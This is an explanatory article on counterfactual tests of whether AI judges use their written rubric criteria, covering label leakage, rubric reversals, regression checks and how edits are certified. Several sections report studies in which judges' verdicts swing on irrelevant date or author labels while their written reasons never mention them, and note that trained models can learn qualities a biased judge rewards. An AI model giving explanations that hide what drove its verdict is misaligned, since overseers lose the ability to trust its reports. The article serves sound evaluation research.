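# Counterfactual tests of whether an AI judge uses its stated criteria

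## What is an AI judge, and what would it mean for one to use its criteria?

An AI judge is a language model that grades text according to written instructions. The text is usually another language model's output, such as an answer to a medical question or a reply that a chatbot is about to send. An early paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), proposed AI judges as a cheaper alternative to human raters for open-ended questions. These questions have no answer key, and older automatic scores, which measure similarity to a reference text, work badly on them. A counterfactual test changes one thing in the judge's instructions or in the text it grades, then checks whether the judge's decision changes when, and only when, it should.

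### The judge and its rubric

The instructions contain criteria, which are the individual requirements that the judge has to apply, such as a checklist item, a policy rule or a reference answer. The full set of criteria, with any weights and score levels, is the rubric, and the judge's output is the verdict. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition.

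Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example of the atomic kind. A patient reports that ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, have not helped, and the reply suggests adding a thiazide diuretic such as hydrochlorothiazide at 12.5 mg. A stripped-down prompt for judging that reply might run:

> Read the conversation below. Criterion: the last reply names a specific starting dose. Does the reply meet the criterion? Answer "yes" or "no".

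The simplest verdict is a pass or fail on one criterion. If the prompt asks how clearly the reply explains the dose, from 1 to 5, the verdict is a score. If it shows two replies and asks which explains the dose better, the verdict is a choice, often with a tie allowed. Choices require many comparisons, since twenty systems make 190 pairs on every question. Scores are likely to drift more than choices when the judge model changes, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

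Real prompts are longer but have the same structure. The grader for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, receives a conversation and one rubric item, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reproduces the prompt, which includes the instruction to report "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good or not", because some of the criteria describe faults. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reuses the prompt for mental health conversations and also prints the prompt's worked example, in which a reply correctly says that smoking is bad and the criterion is about failing to give the correct answer. The right verdict is false because the reply does not have that fault, but a judge that reported the reply's quality would return true.

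### Where verdicts go

People mostly use an AI judge's verdicts in aggregate, most visibly in benchmark rankings. *BenGER* (2026) ranks AI systems on German legal reasoning, with GPT-5.4-mini as the main judge. The judge sees the task, a reference solution and the solution under review, which it scores on a weighted rubric. In that rubric, 90 of 100 points go to the steps of the formal German legal opinion: posing the question, defining the rule, applying it and concluding. If the judge were actually rewarding polished German, the results would still look like a ranking of legal reasoning.

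AI judges also serve as safety filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a developer's written policy and a piece of content, then return a classification with reasoning. Developers can change the rules by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. Older filters learned from thousands of labelled examples and did not take the policy as input. OpenAI uses a related internal model, Safety Reasoner, to block unsafe images and videos as its products generate them, and reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of computing power in some launches.

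AI judges are also used in training, where a judge's habits can end up in another model. Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, pioneered the use of written principles to steer AI feedback. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. One model writes two responses to a question. A second model, the judge, reads the question, the responses labelled A and B, and a principle drawn at random from a short list. One principle is, roughly, to choose the response that is less of a threat to humanity. The probabilities that the judge assigns to A and B become a training label, without any human comparing the two responses. The researchers use many such labels to train a preference model, which can score any response, and then train a chatbot by reinforcement learning to earn high scores.

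Judges now often supply the training reward directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a common scheme in which the judge scores a response on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. *Rubricon* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to score the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, against rubrics during training, and then to grade the finished model on held-out tasks. Using the same judge for both is convenient but risky. If the judge favors qualities that the rubrics don't mention, the smaller model would learn to produce them and then get higher grades for them on the held-out tasks.

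### What "using" a criterion means

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) opens with Kant's account of judgment as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. A judge therefore takes two inputs, the thing being judged and the rule. We can write the judge as a function J(x, c), where x is the response together with the question it answers (or both responses, if the judge has to choose) and c is the criteria. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes the judge as a function of the candidates alone, which is fine for cataloguing formats but leaves out the criteria, which matter here. The older safety filters were functions of x alone. An AI judge also takes c as an input, but whether c affects the verdict has to be tested by experiment.

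Let T(x, c) be the right verdict on response x under criterion c. A judge uses criterion c on response x if its verdict would have been different had the criterion been changed in a way that changes the right verdict. In symbols, J(x, c′) ≠ J(x, c) for a replacement criterion c′ with T(x, c′) ≠ T(x, c). If the criterion for the blood pressure reply is changed to "the last reply names no specific dose", the right verdict changes from yes to no even though the reply is the same, and the verdict of a judge that uses its criterion changes too. Bagaria and colleagues rely on the same idea when they argue that a criterion-sensitive judge should reverse its verdict when the criterion's meaning is reversed.

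The definition is causal because it concerns what the verdict depends on. Testing for that dependence takes more than one verdict, since the judge has to be run again under a different criterion. Use can also be partial, as a judge may use a criterion on some responses and ignore it on others.

When a model is trained on a rubric with K criteria and weights w₁ to w_K, its reward is w₁J(x, c₁) + … + w_K J(x, c_K), where J(x, c) is the judge's score for output x on criterion c. Suppose the judge ignores the criteria and returns the same number g(x) for each one. The reward then becomes (w₁ + … + w_K) g(x), so twenty carefully written criteria train the model toward whatever g measures, just as one vague criterion would.

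Kundu and colleagues came close to running a counterfactual test on a whole training set. They built two preference models from the same questions and pairs of responses, but the judge applied principles aimed at specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, for the first model and general principles about the good of humanity for the second. The second model was better at picking the response that crowdworkers had found more harmless, and worse at spotting statements in which an AI insists on having an identity of its own. Everything else was fixed, so they attributed the difference to the principles. This is decent evidence that the written principles affected the labels overall, but it doesn't show which labels changed or whether those changes were correct.

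### Three things that look like using a criterion

Suppose a judge always picks the more accurate of two answers, whatever its instructions say. Given 100 pairs and a rubric that asks for the more accurate answer, it gets all 100 right and appears to follow the rubric. When the rubric is changed to ask for the shorter answer, regardless of errors, the judge makes the same 100 picks. If the more accurate answer is also the shorter one in 60 of the pairs, the judge scores 60%, and someone who saw only that score might think it understands the new criterion but applies it carelessly. Comparing the two runs shows that it changed none of its verdicts in the 40 pairs where it should have.

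Giving the right verdict is therefore different from using the criterion. A judge can also use the criterion and give the wrong verdict. Suppose a judge reads "under 12 words" as "over 12 words", and the reverse. Its verdicts depend on the criterion, because they change every time somebody swaps one criterion for the other, but they are wrong every time.

Agreement with human graders is the usual evidence that a judge works. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that early studies validated judges mainly by correlating their scores with human ones. The accuracy-loving judge would do well on that measure, since people tend to like accurate answers too. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, go a step further and show that agreement is possible even where the rubric supports no verdict at all. In their example, two responses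 tell somebody how to get to campus. Response A names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. Response B commits to one option and keeps to 12 words. The rubric rewards all four of these virtues without saying how much each one counts. Under one weighting A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under another B wins by the same margin. A human who likes A and a judge that picks A agree with each other, but neither can have got the answer from the rubric. (The example also marks a limit on the definition above: where the criteria do not settle the matter, T(x, c) does not exist, and there is nothing for a test to check.)

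Finally, a judge can cite a criterion in its explanation without having used it. The judge that favors accuracy under any rubric could write that A is better because the rubric's criterion is accuracy and A has the date right. That would be true, but the judge would also have picked A if the criterion had been brevity. Chehbouni and colleagues note that studies of judges' explanations tested whether the explanations were coherent or stable, if they assessed them at all, but not whether they were faithful to how the judge reached its score. They also cite work in which language models often graded by their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, so the concern applies to real judges too.

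### Change with the meaning, hold still for the wording

The causal definition isn't enough by itself, because a judge that changed its verdict after any edit to the prompt would satisfy it. If we reword "names a specific starting dose" as "states exactly what dose to begin with", the right verdict on the blood pressure reply is still yes, so a judge that now returns no is responding to the wording rather than the meaning. The verdict should therefore change when a change in the criterion's meaning changes the right answer, and stay the same when only the wording changes. The second condition isn't enough by itself either, because the judge that favors accuracy regardless of its instructions would meet it.

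This pairing is older than AI judges. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software by its behaviour alone, in *Beyond Accuracy*. It includes two kinds of test adapted from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should matter and checks that the output moves in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. They ran both on commercial programs that rate sentiment, using tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another should not change the rating, but Google's program failed in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but the same program failed in 34.6% of cases.

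An AI judge has two inputs to edit, the criteria and the response, whereas a sentiment program has only one because its criterion is built in. Editing only the criteria shows whether the verdict follows them, and editing only the response shows whether the verdict follows the features they specify. Researchers measure sensitivity, which is how often the verdict changes after edits that should matter, and invariance, which is how often it stays the same after edits that should not.

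Ribeiro and colleagues consider it an advantage that such tests need no answer key, since they check only the relation between two outputs. With an AI judge, nobody has to know the correct grade of a response in advance, but somebody still has to know whether the edit changed that grade, which is hard with some rubrics. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of the rubric OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". People from different political traditions disagree about what those terms cover, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a reworded version still means the same thing.

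## Why are accuracy and the judge's own explanations not enough?

Three checks need only a judge's ordinary output. A team can compare its verdicts with human labels, read its explanations, or test whether its overall verdict follows from its scores on each criterion. These checks are easier than running the judge again under an edited rubric, which requires someone to write the edits and decide how each one should affect the verdict. They catch bad judges, but a judge can pass all three without using its criteria.

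### Matching the labels without the criterion

Agreement with labels is good evidence only if it takes the criterion to get the labels right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, checked whether it does. They trained simple predictors on nothing but the surface of a response: its length, punctuation, formatting, short runs of characters and number of hedging words. The predictors then had to pick the response that the label set prefers out of each pair, where guessing gets 50%. They reached 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. On RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which test the models that score answers during training, they reached 62.4%, and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark, 54.7%. (Chen and colleagues give the range as 55% to 67% across five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses one at a time and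 has no pairs to predict.)

RewardBench shows how hard it is to design this problem away. To stop models from winning by favoring long answers, its design aimed to keep the preferred response no longer than the other one. The preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of the released pairs. Length therefore still helps predict which response is preferred, but the shorter one is now the better guess, and a rule that always picks it without reading either response is right 59.7% of the time.

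Suppose a judge applies the criterion perfectly on half the pairs in MT-Bench and uses only the same surface features as the predictor on the other half. If those features work equally well on both halves, the judge agrees with the labels on 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67.4% = 83.7% of pairs. A reader could conclude from that figure that the judge applies its criterion with occasional mistakes, when it ignored the criterion on half the pairs.

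Chen and colleagues propose reporting validation power, which is how often humans agree with the labels minus how often the best surface-only predictor does. If humans agreed with 80% of the labels in a set and the predictor with 67%, only 13 points of a judge's score could be evidence about the criterion. They also give an extreme case, a dataset from a team that overlaps with theirs, in which the labels only record how each response was generated. The surface-only predictor was right on 99.6% of those pairs, so agreement with those labels is no evidence that a judge understands what they are supposed to measure.

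These results show that a high score on these sets can't rule out a judge that ignores the criterion, but they don't prove that real judges rely on surface features. The predictors learned from the labels, which a judge usually hasn't seen, and part of what they learned was specific to each set. Chen and colleagues could train a predictor on one set and test it on another for only two combinations. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.16 for one and 0.11 for the other, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even the 67.4% on MT-Bench comes to only 0.35 on that scale.

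The MT-Bench figure may be so high because the people who voted really did prefer longer or better formatted answers. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate that explanation from a fault in their account of how labels leak. If people do vote that way, a judge that goes by length would predict human votes fairly well but would still be a poor choice for a rubric about factual accuracy.

Better benchmarks help. RM-Bench came closest to chance, and its makers had written every pair in three levels of style so that style alone would not reveal the answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) audits three benchmarks where a judge has to work out what made an AI system fail. It documents cues that could inflate a judge's score and proposes four tests to report next to that score. But even a perfectly clean label set measures only how often the judge is right under the rubric it was given.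 Experiments that reverse a criterion measure directly whether the judge would have followed a different rubric.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Most judges can write a reason for their verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether those reasons reveal what the judge used. They gave six judges pairs of responses and added a made-up label to each response. For example, one label stated that Response 1 was written recently (in 2025), and the other stated that Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950). The labels covered date, source, education, age, gender and ethnicity. Each judge had to return its choice and a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the judge again on the same two texts.

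They used 100 pairs from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains answers to factual questions in simple language, and LitBench contains creative writing. For each label, they report a verdict shift rate, meant to capture how often the choice changes when the labels swap places, and a cue acknowledgment rate, the share of written reasons that mention the label. The judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

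The published shift figures are net shifts. Each is the percentage of times the judge picks the first response when that response has the favored label, minus the percentage of times it picks the first response when the second has the label. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of pairs on which the verdict changed is at least as large as the published figure. The table shows the results for LitBench, with the net shift first and the acknowledgment rate second.

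| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Human over AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points / 0% | 8 points / 1.5% | 16 points / 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% | 7 / 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% | 45 / 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% | 25 / 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% | 25 / 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% | 11 / 0% |

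Claude-3-Haiku's net shift of 71 points means that swapping the date labels changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, yet none of its 200 written reasons mentions a date. They discuss the quality of the stories, so someone who read all 200 would not learn that the dates decided most of the verdicts.

The judges acknowledged the labels somewhat more often on factual answers. On ELI5, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, though the dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points on the same questions, and it never mentioned the date. Using the date of a factual answer is arguably legitimate, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, but a judge that uses it should say so. Averaged over all judges and labels, the absolute shift was about 18 points on ELI5, with 10% acknowledgment, and about 23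 points on LitBench, with 2%.

The explanations could also mislead by mentioning a factor that had no consistent effect. On ELI5, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 46%. Someone reading those reasons would probably conclude that the judges had a strong racial bias, but swapping the labels produced no consistent preference, with net shifts of 0 and −3 points respectively. (A net shift of zero could still hide changes that cancel out.) So whether an explanation mentions a factor doesn't reliably show whether that factor had an effect.

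These are models from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt asked only for a brief reason, which left little room to list every influence. A judge that writes out long reasoning before its verdict might reveal more. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that judges became more lenient when the prompt mentioned the consequences of their verdicts. It then counted how often DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible, referred to those consequences in its reasoning. It treats the count as a lower bound because a judge can take in the information without writing about it. Even long reasoning may therefore omit what influenced the verdict.

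Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at the explanations more closely, including on items where the verdict stayed the same. They built a dataset of 1,000 summaries and had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare them in pairs. The labels stated whether a language model or an older extractive program had written each summary. The five conditions were no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, an official-looking badge that carried no information, and swapped labels followed by the correct ones. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so the labels gave no reason to prefer either.

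With a plain prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases once they saw the correct labels. When told to go through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts, so on this test an explanation organized by criterion was no sign of a more stable verdict. Making the judges write down evidence with quotations, lock it, and then score only from those notes reduced the figure to between 5% and 22%.

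I would not rely on the exact figures. The judges with the plain prompt almost never declared a tie, even between paraphrases, so their first verdicts were close to arbitrary and easy to overturn. No condition asked the judge again without new labels, so some of the changes may come from being asked twice. With correct labels, all the movement in first verdicts went toward the summary that the labels favored, but with swapped labels almost none did. This is puzzling because a judge that followed the labels would have moved toward the favored summary both times.

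The result on explanations has a similar problem. Tapwal and colleagues report that when the verdict was the same with and without labels, the explanation still changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5 on their formula, so these numbers are implausibly high for two explanations of the same choice. The safest reading is that the wording changed a good deal while the verdict did not. Marioriyad and colleagues found the reverse, that the verdict changed and the explanation didn't mention why. Both results are reasons to treat the explanation as another output of the judge rather than a record of how it reached its verdict.

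### Verdicts that follow from the judge's own scores

The third check avoids both human labels and written reasons. Many rubrics ask the judge for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. If the judge follows the rubric, the scores should largely determine the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence and measure it by regression. Let fᵢ₁ to fᵢₖ be the judge's scores on k criteria for item i, and let oᵢ be its overall verdict as a number. The simpler of their two models is

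oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

where each β is the weight that fits the judge's verdicts best and εᵢ is the remainder that the scores don't explain. The second model adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a less simple way. The result is the share of the variance in verdicts that the model explains,

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the verdict that the model predicts and ō is the average verdict. Feuer and colleagues take the higher R² of the two models. A value of 1 means that the scores fully determine the verdict, and 0 means that they are no help in predicting it.

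They applied this to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, with correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as the criteria. R² was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.55 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, two open models that can reason before they answer, it was 0.48 and 0.29 with reasoning on, and about 0.40 and 0.10 with it off. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) later repeated the range of 0.10 to 0.74 and treated the unexplained part as a measure of implicit bias.

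That is a strong reading of a low R², because random noise lowers R² too. Suppose a judge's verdict is exactly the average of its scores plus some random error. R² is then V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the averages and N is the variance of the error. With V = 1 and N = 0.25, R² is 0.8. If the same judge grades responses that are more alike, so that V is 0.25, R² falls to 0.5, even though the judge uses its criteria exactly as before. The noise can be considerable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average when two judges saw the same question again at temperature 1.

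Coarse scores have a similar effect. The judges in the Arena-Hard study gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5. Suppose a judge reached its verdict by averaging its five scores and rounding the result. Averages of 2.6 and 3.4 would both become 3, though their totals differ by four points. Averages of 3.4 and 3.6 would become 3 and 4, though their totals differ by only one point. This judge would follow its rubric exactly, but no smooth formula would predict its verdicts perfectly. The study's data handling may have added to the problem, since a judgment that the software failed to read counted as "no preference".

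The instructions also told the judge to consider how much each criterion should weigh for the kind of question. A judge that followed this instruction would give correctness more weight on a mathematics question and style more weight on a poem. A regression with one set of weights for all questions would count some of the effect of these changes as unexplained variance, even though the judge was following its instructions.

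A high R² can also mislead. The judge from the first section that returns the same number g(x) for every criterion would get an R² of 1 if it also returned g(x) as its overall verdict. Psychologists call a milder form of this the halo effect, where a general impression of a person influences the rating of each trait. Feuer and colleagues looked for this effect and found rank correlations above 0.93 between the scores on most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is expected because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but correlations this high make it hard to believe that the judges were assessing five separate qualities.

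Their judges gave all six scores in one pass, so a single impression could easily affect several of them. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably, but not the ranking of the systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments for its main results for this reason. Separate judgments should reduce this halo effect, but they can't ensure that each score depends on its own criterion.

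Another gap in the method is that the regression fits its weights to the judge's verdicts. If a rubric makes correctness count for most of the grade but the judge goes entirely by its score for style, the regression will put all the weight on style and fit perfectly. A good fit shows only that the verdicts are consistent with the scores under some weighting, which may not be the one the judge was given.

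In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a newer judge, Anthropic's Opus model, graded slide decks for investment banking. A single cutoff of 70 on its total scores reproduced 86% of its 153 verdicts, although decks that scored between 56 and 79 could receive either verdict. Its verdicts therefore mostly agree with its totals, but analyzing those totals cannot show whether they reflect the criteria or a general preference for polished slides.

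### What an intervention adds

Comparing labels, reading explanations and running a regression all use output that the judge produced under one rubric. If that rubric asks for accuracy, the judge from the first section that always favors accuracy can give the same verdicts, scores and explanations as a judge that follows whatever rubric it gets. If they do, any statistic computed from that output will be the same for both judges, however many verdicts are collected, so telling them apart requires changing the rubric.

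Zhu (2026) makes a related point in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, that a judge's reliability statistics can depend more on the answers it grades than on the judge itself. These statistics are borrowed from educational testing and can be computed without correct labels. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 computed from the error-free answer key. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge itself needs either correct labels or some variation on the judge's side, such as different wordings of its instructions. We can use labels to measure how often the judge is wrong, and variation to find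 out what its verdicts depend on.

The study of swapped labels is an example of the second kind of evidence. The judge's written reasons gave no sign that the dates mattered, and their effect appeared only when the dates were changed while the two stories stayed the same. Swapping ethnicity in the same way had no consistent effect, although the written reasons had suggested one. Neither test required knowing which response was better or trusting the judge's explanation.

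However, swapping an irrelevant label can only show that a judge uses something it should ignore. Testing whether it uses its rubric requires editing the criteria, or the property of the response that they cover, and predicting what the verdict should then be.

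## How is a counterfactual test built?

To build a counterfactual test, the tester picks one criterion, edits either the instructions or the response, and writes down what the verdict should be after the edit. The tester then checks that the edit did what was intended, runs the judge on both versions, and compares the verdicts. Most of the work goes into the edit, because a faulty edit can make a good judge appear to fail.

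### Choosing what to change

A test should change only one criterion, because if two change together, the tester can't tell which one affected the verdict. That criterion also has to determine the correct verdict on the test responses, or there is nothing to compare the judge's verdict with. A criterion with little weight may not do this. Suppose a rubric gives 5 of its 100 points for naming a starting dose, and the pass mark is 70. A response that scores 85 would score 80 without the dose, so it should still pass. To test that criterion, the tester would have to look at the judge's score for the dose alone or use responses that score close to the pass mark.

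Editing the judge's instructions leaves the response unchanged, so a change in the verdict can't be due to a difference in the response. The tester can also reuse one edited criterion on hundreds of responses. Editing the response is closer to how people use judges, because they apply a fixed rubric to varying responses, but it is hard to change only one property of a text.

The table shows the main operations, using the reply from the first section that suggests hydrochlorothiazide at 12.5 mg but doesn't mention how often to take it. The original criterion is "the reply names a specific starting dose", and the right verdict is yes.

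| Operation | Example | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the criterion | "The reply states exactly what dose to begin with" | Yes, as before |
| Reverse it | "The reply names no specific dose" | No |
| Tighten it | "The reply names a specific starting dose and how often to take it" | No |
| Loosen it | "The reply names a specific drug, with or without a dose" | Yes, as before |
| Remove it | A longer rubric loses its item about the dose | None on the dose; a total without its points |
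| Reweight it | The dose counts for 50 points instead of 5 | Yes on the dose, but a new total |
| Edit the graded property | The reply loses the words "12.5 mg" | No |
| Edit another property | The reply becomes a bulleted list | Yes, as before |

Tightening a criterion can only change the correct verdict from yes to no, and loosening it can only change a no to a yes. The reply in the table already meets the original criterion, so loosening it doesn't change the correct verdict. Testing whether a judge applies the looser criterion requires a reply that fails the original one, such as a reply that names a drug without a dose.

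Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used this one-way logic to test judges that decide whether an AI agent behaved safely. Their strict policy treats sharing a user's data as unsafe unless the user authorized that exact recipient. Their lenient policy treats it as unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one should change verdicts only from unsafe to safe. However, the judge must also answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and lean toward "safe" under the lenient one, so a changed verdict could come from the new threshold or just from the new instruction about doubtful cases.

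Reweighting is most useful when the judge has to choose between two responses. In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar built pairs of two-sentence biographies in which every statement is true. The two biographies of Loretta Graziano Breuning give the same occupation, but one names happiness as her field of work and the other names management. If the rubric gives 3 points for happiness and 1 for management, the first biography should win. If the weights are swapped, the second should win. A judge can't choose between them by accuracy because both are accurate.

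### Writing down the expected verdict

The tester has to record the expected verdict before running the judge, because otherwise it's too easy to explain away a surprise. If the judge still answers yes after the tester tightens a criterion, the tester might decide that the new wording wasn't much stricter after all and count the result as a pass.

For a score, the tester usually predicts a direction rather than an exact number. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, describe an automated system that reads a judge's criterion and writes tests for it. One of its tests for a toxicity judge starts with a neutral summary of a neighborhood program. The edited version adds a sentence comparing the local association to a daycare room and recommending very large print, with pictures. It contains no swear words, but it is clearly insulting. The prediction is

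score(edited) ≥ score(original) − ε

where ε is a small allowance for random variation. The toxicity score may rise or stay the same, but it should not fall by more than ε. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed a similar margin of 0.1 when they added insults in their sentiment tests. These predictions are weak, since a judge that gives every text the same toxicity score would satisfy them. To catch that judge, the tester has to require the score to rise by some minimum amount.

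The expected verdict also depends on the criterion. Rewriting a casual answer in formal language should change the verdict if the rubric grades tone, but not if it grades accuracy. In Ludwick and Hsiao's example, added detail should lower a score for concision, but raise a score for coverage if the answer had left that detail out. So no single list of "harmless" edits works for testing every judge.

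Their experiment gives some idea of how often such a list fails. They compared their system with the Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool with a fixed library of edits, such as rewording a response or changing its formatting. A panel of AI checkers judged the 35 combinations of seven kinds of edit and five criteria, and found that in 10 of them the edit and its predicted effect did not suit the criterion.

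The size of an edit also doesn't determine whether the right verdict changes. Chen and colleagues, who built a counterfactual test as well as the benchmark audit described in the previous section, point out that changing two words can alter the right verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged. This limits automatic filters that measure only how much the text changed. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training models that score responses, keeps an edited response only if it differs from the original and has a token overlap of at least 0.55 with it. The limit is stricter for mathematics and code, where a tiny edit can make a right answer wrong. Such a filter catches edits that failed completely, but it couldn't sort criteria by meaning. For example, "The reply names a specific dose" and "the reply names no specific dose" have opposite meanings but differ by one word. "The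 reply states exactly what amount to take" shares only two words with the first version and means nearly the same.

### Checking the edit

Ludwick and Hsiao separate three ways in which a planned test can go wrong. The operation may not suit the criterion, the edited text may not carry out the operation, or the predicted effect may not apply to that particular text. They estimate the share of usable tests by multiplying the three pass rates:

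P(usable) = P(operation suits criterion) × P(text carries it out) × P(prediction applies)

Each factor is calculated using only the tests that passed the earlier checks. For their own system, the product is 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57, so more than four in ten planned tests would have been faulty. Claude Opus 5 wrote the edits, so the faults were not due to a weak model.

Faulty tests distort the results in a predictable way. Let R be the judge's true sensitivity, S its true invariance, and q the share of supposedly meaning-changing edits that actually leave the right verdict as it was. On the faulty edits, the judge changes its verdict only as often as it does after any harmless edit, which is 1 − S. The tester will therefore measure

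measured sensitivity = (1 − q)R + q(1 − S)

A perfect judge, with R = S = 1, would score only 1 − q. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) gives a realistic size for q. It tests AI reviewers by damaging the reasoning in research papers, and its annotators judged 88% of these edits correct. If the other 12% did no damage, a perfect reviewer would seem to miss 12% of the flaws. The annotators disagreed most about edits to conclusions and findings. For instance, an inserted "significant" could be read as a false statistical claim or just as emphasis.

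That study checked its harmless edits much less thoroughly, with one author reviewing ten of each type because the edits were so simple. This may have been enough there, but Chen and colleagues found that harmless edits can be harder to write than harmful ones. Their criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A harmful edit might change the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin to the claim that it improves performance in all basins. Human annotators confirmed the intended effect of 246 of 288 harmful edits, but of only 96 of 190 edits meant to be harmless.

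Edits that made sentences longer caused most of the problems. The model that wrote them had padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", each adding a claim that was not in the evidence. In 31 of 46 pairs in an early batch, most annotators thought one version claimed too much. A perfect judge would have changed its verdict on those 31 and appeared unstable. Asking the model to avoid such phrases didn't work, even after three revisions of the prompt. A program that rejected sentences containing listed phrases reduced the number of such pairs to 5 of 46.

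### How people certify edits

Weng and colleagues asked three annotators to compare each rewritten policy with the original on six dimensions:

- **Force:** whether "must" is still "must" and "should" still "should".
- **Scope:** whether the policy covers the same behavior.
- **Exceptions:** whether the same exceptions apply under the same conditions.
- **Burden of proof:** whether the same party has to justify itself.
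- **Default rule:** whether the verdict in uncertain cases stays the same.
- **Threshold:** whether an action has to be equally serious to count as unsafe.

The three annotators rated each of the six dimensions as preserved, weakened or broken. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three rated every dimension as preserved. They rated the dimensions before giving an overall opinion, so that the overall opinion could not influence those ratings. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed on the first attempt, and the researchers had the generator model rewrite the rest until they passed.

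Requiring unanimity is strict, but it still depends on how carefully the annotators read. In one of the study's examples, a ban on sharing "private information without verified authorization" is rewritten as a supposedly equivalent ban on disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". A lawyer could object that a company's trade secrets are confidential without being private, and that an employer can authorize a disclosure to which the person concerned never consented. If so, the rewrite changes the policy's scope, and a judge whose verdict changed in response would be wrongly marked down.

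The same check is useful for edits that are supposed to change the meaning. Weng and colleagues also tested rewrites that weakened "must not" to "should avoid", or that described safe behavior before unsafe behavior. The annotators rated 30% of these as preserving all six dimensions. A study that counted them all as real changes would sometimes fault the judge for keeping its verdict when the edit had failed to change the meaning.

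Chen and colleagues instead divided the work among different models and people. A model from one family wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed. Three people then decided which version, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. The judges came from a third group of model families, so no model graded its own family's edits.

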